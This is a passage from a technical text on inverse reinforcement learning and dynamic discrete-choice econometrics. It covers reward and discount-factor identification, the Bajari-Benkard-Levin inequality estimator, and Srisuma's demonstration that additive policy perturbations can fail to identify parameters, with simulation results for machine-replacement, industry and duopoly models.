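### Actions that never appear

The formula for the reward contains log π(a|s), which is minus infinity if the agent never takes action a in state s. Gumbel shocks can be arbitrarily large, so in the logit model every available action has a positive probability. Under this model, an action that never appears in the records was either unavailable or too rare to have been observed yet.

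Suppose the log contains 100 decisions about new machines and no replacements. At the 95 percent level, this is consistent with a true replacement probability of up to about 3 percent. If the replacement probability for old machines is still 0.4, the observer can conclude that μ is at least about 3.1 and R at least about 8.9. He gets no upper limit on either cost, so he again has inequalities instead of equations.

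If an agent has never taken an action, its transition probabilities may be unknown as well as its payoff, as for a firm that has never entered a foreign market. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every action has a positive probability and that the agent visits every state infinitely often. Van der Laan and colleagues assume one minimum probability for all actions in all states.

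### Where the discount factor can come from

If the reward is unrestricted, the choices contain no information about the discount factor β. The log-probability reward gives every state a value of zero, so it fits the same behaviour at any β. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with observing that any dynamic model of this kind has a static equivalent with β = 0.

Hao and colleagues report that most applied studies therefore assume an annual discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. They also list several studies that estimated the factor and found values below 0.9, so the usual assumption may overstate how patient people and firms are.

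Estimating β requires more restrictions on the reward. According to Hao and colleagues, determining both the reward and the discount factor takes at least |S| + 1 restrictions, which is three for a machine with two ages. The cost formula supplies only two, by making replacement cost the same at both ages and maintenance twice as expensive at age 2, so R could vary with β.

A third age would be enough. Suppose the replacement probabilities are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 at ages 1, 2 and 3, and that a kept machine of age 3 stays at age 3. Keeping a machine of age 2 or 3 leads to the same state, so the difference in log odds between those ages is just the extra maintenance, 0.981. Between ages 1 and 2, the log odds rise by 1.558. This is the extra maintenance plus β[V(2) − V(3)], and V(2) − V(3) = log 0.4 − log 0.2 = 0.693. If maintenance is proportional to age, then

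$$\beta = \frac{1.558 - 0.981}{0.693} \approx 0.83.$$

A weaker assumption, that maintenance costs rise at least as fast later in a machine's life as they do earlier, gives a lower bound on β. The increase from age 1 to age 2 is 1.558 − 0.693β, and under this assumption it can't exceed 0.981, so β is at least 0.83. If the observer assumes only that older machines cost more to maintain, he learns nothing about β, because any β below one satisfies that condition.

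Hao and colleagues show that, in general, shape restrictions on the payoffs, such as monotonicity and concavity, become polynomial equations and inequalities in the discount factor β, with degree at most the number of states, |S|. Abbring and colleagues had already shown that at most |S| values of β remain if two known state–action pairs have the same payoff and one action has zero payoff. Shape restrictions can rule out some of these values.

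The estimate of β is reliable only if the assumed shape of the cost function is correct. If the machine's costs accelerate with age but an observer assumes that they are proportional to age, he will underestimate the manager's patience, and he cannot detect the error from the three probabilities.

### Rewards over a fixed period

A known end date can also reveal the reward, even without a cost formula, if the observer knows β. Suppose the manager will make two decisions before the business closes, and the machine is worthless afterwards. In the last period she has no future to consider, so her choices reveal the difference between the payoffs of replacing and keeping at each age. In the first period, she also considers whether she will have a new machine or an old one in the last.

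With μ = 1.79, R = 5.24 and β = 0.9, she replaces a new machine with probability 0.12 in the first period and 0.03 in the last. The drop shows how much more a new machine is worth than an old one in the final period. That difference and her choice probabilities in the last period determine all four payoffs up to a common constant.

Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work. The reward must stay the same over time, the agent must be able to reach every state by the final decision, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different patterns of time spent in each state.

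If the reward can change every period, the ambiguity returns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose looking for the reward that changes least often. This would suit a log in which the machine's supplier raises its price once. Their algorithm starts at the end of the log and works backwards, finding the longest stretch that one fixed reward can explain before starting another. They prove that it finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time, which is unusual because problems of this type are generally hard to solve exactly.

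The guarantee covers only the number of changes, and if several rewards can explain a stretch, the algorithm picks one. Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a small number of unknown features with weights that vary over time. Finding the fewest features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which they approximate with an easier convex problem. Both methods require known transition probabilities. The experiments use small gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares.

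### How precise the estimates are

Small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can greatly change the estimated rewards, especially for rare actions. With 100 decisions about new machines, the standard error of a replacement probability of 0.1 is 0.03. An estimate of 0.07 would raise the observer's figure for R from 5.24 to 6.34, and an estimate of 0.13 would lower it to 4.41.

In larger problems, the observer may use flexible machine-learning methods to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities. These estimates are often biased, and the bias carries over into any value calculated from them. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction that removes the leading part of this error. If the initial estimates improve quickly enough as the number of recorded histories grows, the final error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The confidence intervals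 are then valid in large samples, and no other regular estimator has a smaller variance in the limit. The method doesn't require a formula for the reward, but it does assume logit choice, a known discount factor and a policy that doesn't change over time.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how quickly reward estimates improve with data when rewards are weighted sums of known features and the number of periods is fixed. The error is how much worse the estimated reward predicts the agent's histories than the best reward in the same class. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of histories. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave only 1/√n for comparable measures of error. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as much data, rather than the hundred times that those results suggested.

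The squared error in the feature weights also falls as 1/n, but it doesn't count changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same, so a fast rate doesn't help to separate a reward from its shaped versions. The upper bounds hold even if the agent doesn't follow the model exactly or misses some states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on the bound for the error in the weights by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct.

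The estimator uses counterfactual comparisons directly. For each candidate reward, it finds the policy with the highest value, including the entropy bonus, and measures how far the recorded behaviour falls short of that value. It then picks the reward with the smallest shortfall. This gives the same answer as choosing the reward that makes the observed choices most likely when data are unlimited, but the two methods can differ when data are limited and transitions are random. In that case, minimising the shortfall is easier to compute because it remains a convex problem.

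## The two-step inequality estimator of Bajari, Benkard and Levin

Measuring how far behaviour falls short of the best policy requires finding that policy again for every candidate reward. Bajari and colleagues avoid this by comparing the observed behaviour with a list of alternative policies that the observer chooses. The observer first estimates how the agent behaves and how the state changes, then searches for the parameters θ that come closest to making the observed behaviour at least as good as every alternative.

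If the manager chose optimally, the observer can estimate an optimal policy for the true costs from her log instead of solving for one. This saves the most computation when several firms compete. Each firm's best policy then depends on its rivals' policies, so predicting behaviour for a candidate θ means finding an equilibrium, in which every firm responds optimally to the others. Repeating that calculation for every candidate in a search is impractical for realistic industries. The observer instead estimates the rivals' policies from the data and holds them fixed while he changes one firm's policy. The model may have many equilibria, but all the data must come from the same one.

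### Estimating the policy

In the machine example, the observer starts with the share of decisions at each machine age in which the manager replaced the machine. To simulate her behaviour, he also needs her cutoffs, which are differences in action values. He can recover them from these shares. If the two shocks are independent standard normal variables, a share of 10 percent corresponds to a cutoff of about 1.81.

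With many states, separate estimates of the policy in each state are very noisy, so the observer may want to smooth them. Bajari and colleagues recommend smoothing with a flexible formula, because a rigid one can produce a policy that is not optimal under any parameters.

Many decisions, such as how much to invest, are not choices from a short list. For these, Bajari and colleagues assume that a single private shock affects the decision and that the best action rises with the shock. This is true if a higher shock makes each extra unit of the action more profitable, for example by lowering the cost of investing. The firm's largest investments in a given state then go with its highest shocks. If F(a|s) is the share of investments in state s that are no larger than a, and G is the distribution function of the shock, the policy is

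$$\pi(s,\nu) = F^{-1}\big(G(\nu)\,|\,s\big).$$

For example, suppose a firm invests $3 million or less in 90 percent of the periods it spends in some state. Then it must invest $3 million when its shock is at the 90th percentile, which is 1.28 for a standard normal shock. Repeating this for every other percentile gives the whole policy.

The method can fail when two shocks affect the same decision. A firm with private information about both its costs and its demand might charge a high price for either reason, and the distribution of its prices may not be enough to tell the two apart.

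The observer must also see every part of the state that persists over time. Suppose the roads near one garage are bad and wear out its machines faster. If the observer doesn't know this and pools the garage's records with those of other garages, he will estimate a policy that no manager follows. Bajari and colleagues suggest recovering such hidden variables from other data where possible, as economists do when they infer product quality from demand. The observer could also estimate a separate policy for each market, but few data sets are long enough.

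### Forward simulation

To value a policy from a given starting state, the observer simulates what would happen under it:

1. Draw the private shocks from their assumed distribution.
2. Find the action that the policy prescribes for this state and these shocks, and record the payoff.
3. Draw the next state from the estimated transition probabilities.
4. Repeat until discounting makes further payoffs negligible, or until the agent reaches an end point with a known payoff, such as leaving the market.

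The value of one simulated path is the discounted sum of its payoffs, and the average over many paths estimates the value of the policy. The observer estimates the value of an alternative policy in the same way, changing only the rule in step 2. Using the same random draws for both policies in a comparison is usually better, because much of the simulation noise then cancels.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) traces forward simulation to Pakes (1986). Hotz, Miller and colleagues then used it for discrete choices, drawing the actions directly and using the logit formula to account for the shocks. Bajari, Benkard and Levin later drew the shocks instead and calculated the actions from them, so their version also works for continuous decisions and other shock distributions.

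If payoffs are linear in θ, the observer only needs to simulate each policy once. For the machine, he keeps three running totals along each path: the discounted number of replacements, the discounted ages at which the manager keeps the machine, and the discounted shocks. Their averages across paths are the quantities N, A and Z from the machine inequality, so the value of the policy is −RN − μA + Z for any costs R and μ. Valuing 500 alternative policies with 2,000 paths of up to 80 periods each takes up to 80 million simulated periods, and without linearity he would have to recompute the payoffs in all of them for every candidate θ.

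Many costs, including those of entry, exit and investment, enter payoffs linearly. The mean and standard deviation of a normal shock can also enter linearly, because the observer can write the shock as m + κω, where ω is a standard normal variable. The discount factor does not enter linearly, which is one reason to treat it as known.

Simulation also introduces error. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that some industry models have more possible paths than there are atoms in the universe, while researchers simulate only a few million. The resulting bias could be serious, and they know of no practical way to measure it in a given application.

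### Measuring the violations

Let g(x;θ) be the value of the observed policy minus the value of an alternative, where x specifies the alternative, the starting state and, in a game, the firm. The inequality holds if g is at least zero. The observer draws K inequalities from a distribution H of his choosing and estimates each g by simulation. He then picks the θ that minimises

$$Q_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\min\{\hat g(x_k;\theta),\,0\}\big)^2.$$

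Each violated inequality adds the square of its shortfall to this criterion, so doubling a violation quadruples its contribution. Inequalities that hold by any margin add nothing.

The machine with two ages and no shocks shows how this works. The manager keeps new machines and replaces old ones, μ is 1 and β is 0.9. Suppose the observer compares her policy with never replacing and always replacing, starting from a new machine both times. The two differences in value are

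$$g_{never} = 4.74\,(2.9 - R), \qquad g_{always} = 5.26\,(R-1).$$

At R = 2 both are positive, so the criterion is zero. At R = 4 the manager would have done better by 5.21 if she had never replaced a machine, and the criterion is 5.21²/2, or about 13.6. At R = 0.5 she should always have replaced machines, and the criterion is about 3.5. The criterion is zero for every R between 1 and 2.9, which is the identified set when μ is 1.

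The observer can draw alternatives in many ways, such as adding a small random number to every action the estimated policy prescribes or changing the policy in a single state. Some alternatives provide little information about the parameters, and Bajari and colleagues suggest giving these little or no weight. The criterion weights all the chosen inequalities equally. In their 2004 working paper, they said that allowing for differences in how noisy the inequalities are would presumably be more efficient, but that econometricians had not yet worked out how to do this.

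Aguirregabiria and colleagues see an advantage in this freedom, because researchers can focus on the predictions that matter for their question. For example, if a model of an industry describes investment well but exit badly, a researcher who only cares about investment could choose alternatives that change investment. But they warn that the same freedom can hide faults in the model, whether or not the researcher intends it. Granja and Forte (2023), in *Recursivity and the Estimation of Dynamic Games with Continuous Controls*, add that the literature offers little guidance on which alternatives to choose.

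### When the estimates converge on the truth

The estimator is consistent only if, with unlimited data, the criterion is zero at the true parameters and positive everywhere else. It is always zero at the true parameters, because no alternative beats the observed policy under the true reward. It is positive at another θ, and so distinguishes that θ from the truth, only if the alternatives drawn from H can include ones that would beat the observed policy under that θ.

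The support of H must therefore include a wide enough range of alternatives to identify θ. Bajari and colleagues assume this condition and don't prove it for any particular way of drawing alternatives. Srisuma (2013), in *Supplement to "Minimum distance estimators for dynamic games"*, gives examples in which a popular choice of H fails the condition even though the full set of inequalities identifies the parameters.

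The remaining conditions are more technical:

- A finite number of parameters must describe the policy and the transition probabilities, and the observer's estimates of these must converge at the usual rate. This allows unrestricted estimates when states and actions are discrete, but not when they are continuous.
- The simulated values must be right on average and use independent draws for each inequality.
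- As the number of observations n grows, the number of inequalities must grow too, and the number of simulated paths must grow faster than √n.
- The criterion must be smooth enough near the true parameters to have a well-defined curvature there.

Under these conditions, the estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true parameters in large samples, and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Simulation error becomes negligible, so all remaining uncertainty comes from the estimated policy and transition probabilities. The variance is larger when small errors in the estimated policy greatly change the slope of the criterion, and smaller when the criterion curves sharply around its minimum. H affects both, so a poor choice of alternatives can make the estimates imprecise even if those alternatives identify the parameters.

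The variance formula is hard to calculate in practice. Bajari and colleagues recommend resampling instead, for example by repeating the estimation on random subsets of the data and measuring how much the results vary.

With a limited log, some inequalities may fail even at the best θ. The estimated costs then don't fully explain the estimated policy, because a manager with those costs could do better by switching to one of the alternatives.

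### Estimating a set instead of a point

If the inequalities don't identify a single θ, the observer can estimate the whole set of parameters that satisfy them. Bajari and colleagues fix the list of K inequalities and keep every θ for which the criterion comes within a small tolerance of its minimum:

$$\hat\Theta_n = \{\theta : Q_n(\theta) \leq \min_{\theta'} Q_n(\theta') + \tau_n\}.$$

In the example above, a tolerance τ_n of 0.1 widens the range for R from [1, 2.9] to about [0.92, 2.99]. The tolerance guards against estimation error. A small error in the estimated policy can make the inequalities contradict each other slightly, and the criterion may then have a single lowest point. Without a tolerance, the observer would report that point as if the data had identified it.

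As the log grows, every θ in the estimated set gets close to one that satisfies all K inequalities. If the tolerance shrinks to zero more slowly than the error in the criterion, every θ that satisfies the inequalities also gets close to one in the estimated set.

The estimate therefore converges to Θ_K, the set defined by the chosen inequalities, which contains the identified set Θ₀ but may be larger. The estimated bounds are still valid because the true parameters satisfy every chosen inequality, but the bounds may be much wider than necessary.

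To build a confidence region, Bajari and colleagues use a method by Romano and Shaikh that tests each θ separately. The observer calculates the criterion at that θ on many subsamples, multiplies each result by the subsample size, and finds the 95th percentile of these values. He keeps θ if the full-sample criterion, multiplied by the sample size n, is no higher than this percentile. In large samples, the region contains the true parameters at least 95 percent of the time. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) develops methods for long lists of inequalities and uses the two-step procedure as an example.

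Aguirregabiria and colleagues say that in most applications, the researcher's list of alternatives is too short to identify a single θ, so the method estimates a set of values. But Srisuma notes that most applications he knew of assumed point identification. If both are right, some published point estimates may be just one of many values that satisfy the chosen inequalities equally well.

### The simulated machine

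Bajari and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated records of a machine with five ages, independent standard normal shocks, μ = 1, R = 4 and β = 0.9. They drew 200 sets of alternative cutoffs from normal distributions centred on the estimated cutoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the manager replaces 10 percent of machines at some age, moving her cutoff by 0.5 changes that to about 5 or 18 percent, depending on the direction. Srisuma later showed that in problems with two actions, if the full set of inequalities identifies θ, the inequalities from shifting the cutoffs for one period are enough to identify it.

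The table shows results from 500 simulated data sets of each size. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimates.

| Observations | Mean μ | Standard error | Range | Mean R | Standard error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.11–2.03 | 3.57 | 2.35 | 0.60–8.16 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.47–1.48 | 3.75 | 1.26 | 1.92–5.70 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.72–1.37 | 4.00 | 0.78 | 2.94–5.95 |
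| 400 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.79–1.24 | 4.02 | 0.53 | 3.24–4.96 |

With 200 or more observations, the average estimates are almost exactly right. With 50, the estimates of both costs are about 11 percent too low on average, but they vary so much that this bias is a minor concern. Large-sample theory predicts that eight times as much data should cut the standard error by a factor of 2.8. For R it falls by a factor of 4.4, so the theory is inaccurate for the smallest samples.

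Standard errors calculated by resampling are mostly a little too small. With 400 observations, they average 0.39 for R, while the true standard error is 0.53, so confidence intervals based on them would be too narrow.

### The simulated industry

The second test used an industry with up to three firms. Each period, a firm chooses how much to invest in improving its product, and it can leave the market for a fixed scrap value. One potential entrant draws a private entry cost between 7 and 11 and decides whether to enter. The true investment cost was 1 per unit, the scrap value was 6 and the discount factor was 0.925.

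Bajari and colleagues first estimated demand and production costs by standard static methods, and smoothed the observed investment, exit and entry decisions across states. They then created alternative policies by adding random errors to the estimated investment and exit policies, and estimated the value of each from 2,000 simulated paths. One round of estimation took less than a minute.

The average estimate of the investment cost was 1.01 at every sample size, with a standard error of 0.10 for 100 periods of data and 0.05 for 400. The estimates of the scrap value were less accurate. They averaged 5.30 with 100 periods and 5.38 with 400, against a true value of 6, so quadrupling the data removed little of the bias. With 400 periods, the bias of 0.62 was still larger than the standard error of 0.43.

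The bias disappeared when Bajari and colleagues used the true policies instead of estimated ones, so they attributed it to errors in the first step. Entries and exits were rare, with only about 25 in 100 periods, compared with about 250 investment decisions.

The criterion can turn noise into bias because it treats positive and negative errors differently. Suppose an inequality holds with equality, so that g is zero, and the error in estimating it is normal with a standard deviation of one. Positive errors add nothing to the criterion and negative errors add their square, so the inequality adds 0.5 on average even though it holds. If g is one, with the same error, it adds only about 0.08. The criterion therefore favours parameters that satisfy the noisy inequalities by a wide margin, and these may not be the true ones.

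To estimate entry costs, Bajari and colleagues assumed that a firm enters if its cost is below the expected value of being in the market. The share of potential entrants who enter in a given state is therefore the share of entry costs below that value, so each state gives one point on the cost distribution. This method recovered the distribution well without assuming its shape. They also tried assuming a uniform distribution and estimating its limits together with the other parameters. With 400 periods, the estimated limits averaged 6.21 and 11.2, compared with true values of 7 and 11. Resampling gave an average standard error of 0.26 for the lower limit when the true one was 1.00, so an observer would have been far too confident in that estimate.

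Bajari and colleagues also tried a different second step, based on a suggestion by Pakes, Ostrovsky and Berry. The observer uses the estimated values of future states to predict how much firms should invest and how often they should enter or leave, then picks the θ whose predictions best match the data on average. Averaging over many states cancels some of the errors from the first step. With 400 periods, the average estimate of the scrap value was 6.09, with a standard error of 0.18, and the lower limit on entry costs averaged 7.04. The bias was small even with 100 periods.

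Bajari and colleagues attributed the difference to the inequality criterion being nonlinear in the first-step estimates. *Moment Inequalities in the Context of Simulated and Predicted Variables* (2018) offers another explanation, that estimators which select parameters by the level of such a criterion behave irregularly when its inputs are simulated.

Matching averages requires the observer to solve for the best investment in each state, which was easy in this model but may not be in others. It also doesn't extend as easily to models that identify only a set of parameter values. Bajari and colleagues recommend considering it whenever the model is point identified and the averages are easy to compute. Granja and Forte report that applied researchers have mostly used the inequalities anyway, including in studies of environmental regulation and of innovation by car makers.

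## When the chosen alternative policies cannot identify the objective

The inequality estimator converges on the truth only if the observer's alternative policies are varied enough. Bajari and colleagues suggested that one way to create alternatives is to add a small number to every action, but the resulting policies may not be varied enough. Srisuma (2010), in *Estimation of structural optimization models*, showed that even an observer with unlimited data can choose alternatives that do not identify θ, although θ is the only value that satisfies the full set of inequalities.

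### Adding the same amount to every action

Srisuma later published an example with one decision, one unknown parameter and no future. The agent's payoff is

$$u_\theta(a,\varepsilon) = -a^2 + 2\theta a\varepsilon.$$

For example, a shopkeeper might order ice cream each morning. The action a is how far today's order is above or below his usual one. The private shock ε is how much warmer than average he expects the day to be, and θ is how strongly demand responds to temperature. His payoff is θ²ε² − (a − θε)², which is highest when he orders a = θε. The observer therefore sees orders of θ₀ε, where θ₀ is the true value of θ.

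These orders are enough to find θ₀. If the observer knows that ε has a standard deviation of one, for example, the standard deviation of the orders is θ₀. But an observer who uses the inequality estimator learns only what the inequalities for his chosen alternatives imply about θ₀.

Suppose he compares the observed policy with alternatives that add a constant η to every order. The value of the observed policy minus the value of the alternative is

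$$\eta^2 + 2\eta(\theta_0-\theta)E[\varepsilon].$$

If the shock averages zero, the second term disappears and the gap is η². This is never negative, so every θ satisfies the inequality, whichever constant the observer tries.

Now suppose he multiplies every order by η instead. The gap becomes

$$\big[(\theta-\eta\theta_0)^2 - (\theta-\theta_0)^2\big]E[\varepsilon^2].$$

This is negative for multipliers slightly above one if θ is too high, and for multipliers slightly below one if θ is too low. An observer who tries multipliers on both sides of one can therefore rule out every θ except θ₀.

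To see why the two methods differ, suppose each day is either warm (ε = 1) or cold (ε = −1), with equal probability. The true value θ₀ is 1, so the shopkeeper orders one unit more than usual on warm days and one unit less on cold days. The observer is testing θ = 1.5, under which the shopkeeper would have ordered 1.5 units more on warm days and 1.5 units less on cold days.

| Alternative | Change in payoff, warm day | Change in payoff, cold day | Gap |
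|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 to every order | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| Multiply every order by 1.2 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.16 |

Adding 0.2 brings the warm-day order closer to its optimum for θ = 1.5 but moves the cold-day order further from its own. Multiplying by 1.2 improves both orders, so if θ were 1.5, the shopkeeper would have done better under that alternative. The observer can therefore reject θ = 1.5.

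θ affects the expected payoff only through the term 2θE[aε]. Adding η to every action changes E[aε] by ηE[ε], which is zero, so this term is the same for both policies and cancels when the observer compares their expected payoffs.

In 2004, Domínguez and Lobato demonstrated a related problem in econometrics. When a condition must hold at every value of some observed variable, replacing it with a few averages can lose information. Srisuma (2013), in *Minimum distance estimators for dynamic games*, points out that the inequality estimator can lose information even when there is no such variable, and that the known remedies for the older problem don't work for this estimator.

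### What a family of perturbations can test

Srisuma doesn't give a general rule for telling which perturbations will work, but a short calculation provides one for smooth payoffs. Let a₀(ε) be the observed action at shock ε, and let the alternative be a₀(ε) + tδ(ε). The function δ is the *direction* of the perturbation, meaning how much it changes the action at each shock relative to the others. The number t is its size and can be positive or negative. Adding a constant means setting δ to 1, and multiplying every action by 1 + t means setting δ to a₀. The gap is

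$$G(t) = E[u_\theta(a_0,\varepsilon)] - E[u_\theta(a_0+t\delta,\varepsilon)].$$

At t = 0 the two policies are the same and the gap is zero. Its slope there is −E[(∂u_θ/∂a)δ], where ∂u_θ/∂a is the marginal payoff at the observed action. If the slope isn't zero, the gap is negative for small perturbations on one side of zero, and the observer can reject θ. Small perturbations in both directions therefore test only whether

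$$E\Big[\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial a}\,\delta(\varepsilon)\Big] = 0.$$

Larger perturbations add no information if the payoff is concave in the action, meaning that its graph never rises above any of its tangent lines. The payoff from a₀ + tδ is then at most the payoff from a₀ plus tδ times the marginal payoff at a₀. If δ times the marginal payoff averages zero, the alternative can't beat the observed policy at any t. The inequalities for a given δ therefore restrict the reward function no more than this single zero-average equation does, however many values of t the observer checks.

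Under the true θ, the marginal payoff is zero at every shock, as long as the agent isn't at a limit such as zero investment. Under a wrong θ, it may be positive at some shocks and negative at others, and the error goes undetected if these values cancel out when weighted by the direction δ and averaged. The shopkeeper's marginal payoff is 2(θ − θ₀)ε, which averages to zero when δ is constant. If δ = θ₀ε instead, the weighted payoff is 2(θ − θ₀)θ₀ε², which has the same sign on warm and cold days and so doesn't cancel out.

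The argument also covers one-period changes in a dynamic problem if u includes the discounted value of future payoffs. Larger steps then add no information only if the whole sum is concave, which is harder to guarantee than concavity of the current payoff alone.

Adding a different constant to the action in each observed state doesn't help, because the private shock still averages zero within each state. Adding random noise that is independent of the shock doesn't help either. This matters when the observer wants to estimate how variable an agent's costs are. If the cost shock is m + κω, where ω has mean zero and variance one, adding a constant to every action can help identify the average cost m, but not the standard deviation κ. In the simulated industry that Bajari and colleagues used to test their estimator, the cost of investing had no private shock, so this problem didn't arise.

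Multiplying the observed order can fail too. Suppose the observer also has to estimate the shopkeeper's average order, so the payoff is −a² + 2a(θ₁ + θ₂ε), where both parameters are actually 1 and ε has mean zero and variance one. The observed order is then 1 + ε, and multiplying it by different numbers tests only whether θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. The pair (1.5, 0.5) therefore passes for every multiplier. Adding a constant tests whether θ₁ = 1, so an observer who uses both perturbations can find both parameters.

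Srisuma shows only that multiplicative perturbations work in his two examples, and his 2013 paper mentions both additive and multiplicative perturbations as classes that may fail. Granja and Forte nevertheless say that he recommends multiplicative perturbations.

When payoffs are linear in the parameters, the observer can check for this problem before estimating anything. Each direction, in each starting state, gives one linear equation in θ whose coefficients depend only on the observed policy and the distributions of the states and shocks. If a parameter has a coefficient of zero in every equation, the alternatives provide no information about it. For concave payoffs, the observer needs at least as many independent equations as parameters.

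### Two firms with private costs

Srisuma's second example is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce. The price is x[1 − θ₁(a₁ + a₂)], where a₁ and a₂ are the two quantities and x is a demand level that everyone sees. Firm i's cost per unit is θ₂εᵢ, where εᵢ is a private shock with mean zero and variance one. The parameter θ₁ therefore measures how quickly the price falls as output rises, and θ₂ measures how much costs vary. Each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. In equilibrium it produces

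$$a_i = \frac{1}{3\theta_1} - \frac{\theta_2\,\varepsilon_i}{2x\theta_1}.$$

If both parameters are 0.2, a firm produces 1.67 units on average. When x = 2, its output falls by 0.25 for each unit increase in the cost shock. The average output determines θ₁, and the spread of output then determines θ₂.

Now let the observer add η to one firm's output while the rival behaves as before. Writing θ₀₁ for the true value of θ₁, the gap is

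$$-\eta x\Big(1-\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_{01}}\Big) + \theta_1 x\eta^2.$$

The inequalities do not contain θ₂. If θ₁ were 0.22, the firm could earn about 0.022 more by producing 0.2 units less when x = 2, so the observer can reject that value. But if he uses the correct θ₁, any value of θ₂ satisfies the inequalities, whether 0.01 or 100.

Multiplying the firm's output identifies both parameters, but Srisuma's formula for the gap shows that this works only if demand has more than one level. If x were always 2, the pair θ₁ = 0.202 and θ₂ ≈ 0.335 would satisfy the inequality for every multiplier, although θ₂ is far too high. The slightly wrong θ₁ gives the firm an incentive to produce less on average, which exactly offsets its incentive to respond more strongly to costs. At x = 4 the two effects no longer cancel, and under these parameters the firm would gain from cutting its output by 1 percent.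 The observer therefore has to check the inequality separately at each demand level, because averaging over the two levels would leave one equation for two unknowns.

Even then, the observer learns very little about θ₂ from multiplying the policy. Suppose the observer has the correct θ₁ but tries θ₂ = 0.3. When x = 2, only multipliers between 1 and about 1.022 beat the observed policy, and the best of them raises expected profit by 0.00014, from about 1.16. A firm with more variable costs would want to respond more strongly to them, but multiplying the policy also raises average output, which was already right. An alternative that changes only the response to cost shocks can raise profit by about 0.006, or 45 times as much.

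### The simulated duopoly

Srisuma tested the inequality estimator on simulated records of these two firms. He set both parameters to 0.2 and drew x as 2 or 4 with equal probability. He drew the added constants from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the multipliers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same variance. He used 2,000 simulations to calculate expected profits.

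Both methods estimated θ₁ accurately. With 1,000 observations, the standard deviation of the estimates was below 0.001. The table shows the results for θ₂ from 500 data sets of each size, with 300 inequalities. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contain the true value.

| Perturbation | Observations | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
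| Additive | 100 | 0.183 | 0.158 | 0.261 | 93.0% |
| Additive | 500 | 0.176 | 0.117 | 0.201 | 93.8% |
| Additive | 1,000 | 0.171 | 0.106 | 0.183 | 94.0% |
| Multiplicative | 100 | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.262 | 94.0% |
| Multiplicative | 500 | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.095 | 92.6% |
| Multiplicative | 1,000 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 92.8% |

With additive perturbations, more data makes the average estimate worse. The bias grows from −0.017 with 100 observations to −0.029 with 1,000, where the median estimate is about half the true value. The standard deviation falls by 30 percent, whereas an estimator that converges at the usual rate would cut it by more than two thirds with ten times as much data. With multiplicative perturbations, the bias is 0.002 at 1,000 observations, and the standard deviation falls by about three quarters.

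Srisuma explains the growing bias by noting that identification is lost completely only in the limit. In a finite sample, chance still makes some values of θ fit better than others, so the estimator always returns a number. In the shopkeeper example, if the simulated shocks average 0.02 instead of zero, adding any constant between 0 and 0.02 appears to beat the observed policy under θ = 1.5. The observer might take this as evidence against θ = 1.5, when it only reflects an error in the simulation.

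The problem is not visible in the coverage figures either. Under additive perturbations, 94 percent of the intervals contain the true value of θ₂ at 1,000 observations, close to the intended 95 percent. But the standard deviation is 0.183, so a typical interval extends about 0.36 on either side of the estimate. That is nearly twice the true value, and the intervals usually contain θ₂ because they are so wide.

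The multiplicative estimates have a different fault. With 1,000 observations, most are very close to the truth but a few are far away, so the middle half span only about 0.006 while the standard deviation of the full set is 0.064. This is plausible because few multipliers provide any information about θ₂. When the observer tests θ₂ = 0.3, for example, he can expect only about four of his 300 multipliers to fall between 1 and 1.022.

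Using 600 inequalities instead of 300 did not solve the problem with additive perturbations. The average squared error at 1,000 observations fell from 0.034 to 0.017, but the bias still grew with the sample size, from 0.001 to −0.017. For multiplicative perturbations, the squared error rose from 0.004 to 0.007. Srisuma concludes that his experiments were too small to show how the number of inequalities affects the estimates.

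An observer could have caught the error in the additive estimates by checking the behaviour they imply. If θ₂ were 0.106, a firm's output would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 when x = 2, but the observed value is 0.25. Srisuma's own estimator uses this kind of comparison, choosing the θ whose predicted distribution of actions is closest to the observed one.

### Moving cutoffs when actions are discrete

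Srisuma found a family of alternative policies that loses no information when the agent chooses between two actions. Each alternative slightly moves the agent's cutoff for one period and then returns to the observed policy.

For example, the manager of the two-age machine with logit shocks replaces an old machine when ν(1) − ν(0) exceeds 0.41. With β = 0.9, her behaviour implied μ = 1.79 and R = 5.24. Suppose the observer instead tries a higher cost, R = 6.24, and leaves μ unchanged. If the manager follows the observed policy from the next period on, her cutoff today should then be about 1.19.

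The observer now raises the cutoff for old machines from 0.41 to 0.91. This changes the decision only when the difference between the shocks lies between those two numbers. In those cases the manager replaced the machine, and under the alternative she keeps it. If the cutoff should be 1.19, each change is an improvement. Together they raise her expected value by about 0.06, so he can reject R = 6.24.

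Adding a constant to the shopkeeper's orders failed because gains on warm days cancelled losses on cold ones. Gains and losses can't cancel here, because a small move towards the cutoff that θ implies changes decisions only where the change is better under θ. If θ doesn't fit the observed behaviour perfectly, it must imply a different cutoff in at least one state, and moving the cutoff in that state slightly towards the implied one violates an inequality. The observer only needs to try small moves in both directions in every state.

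The proof assumes the observer knows the exact replacement probabilities and makes no simulation errors. It also requires shocks that can take any real value, since otherwise a small move might not change any decisions.

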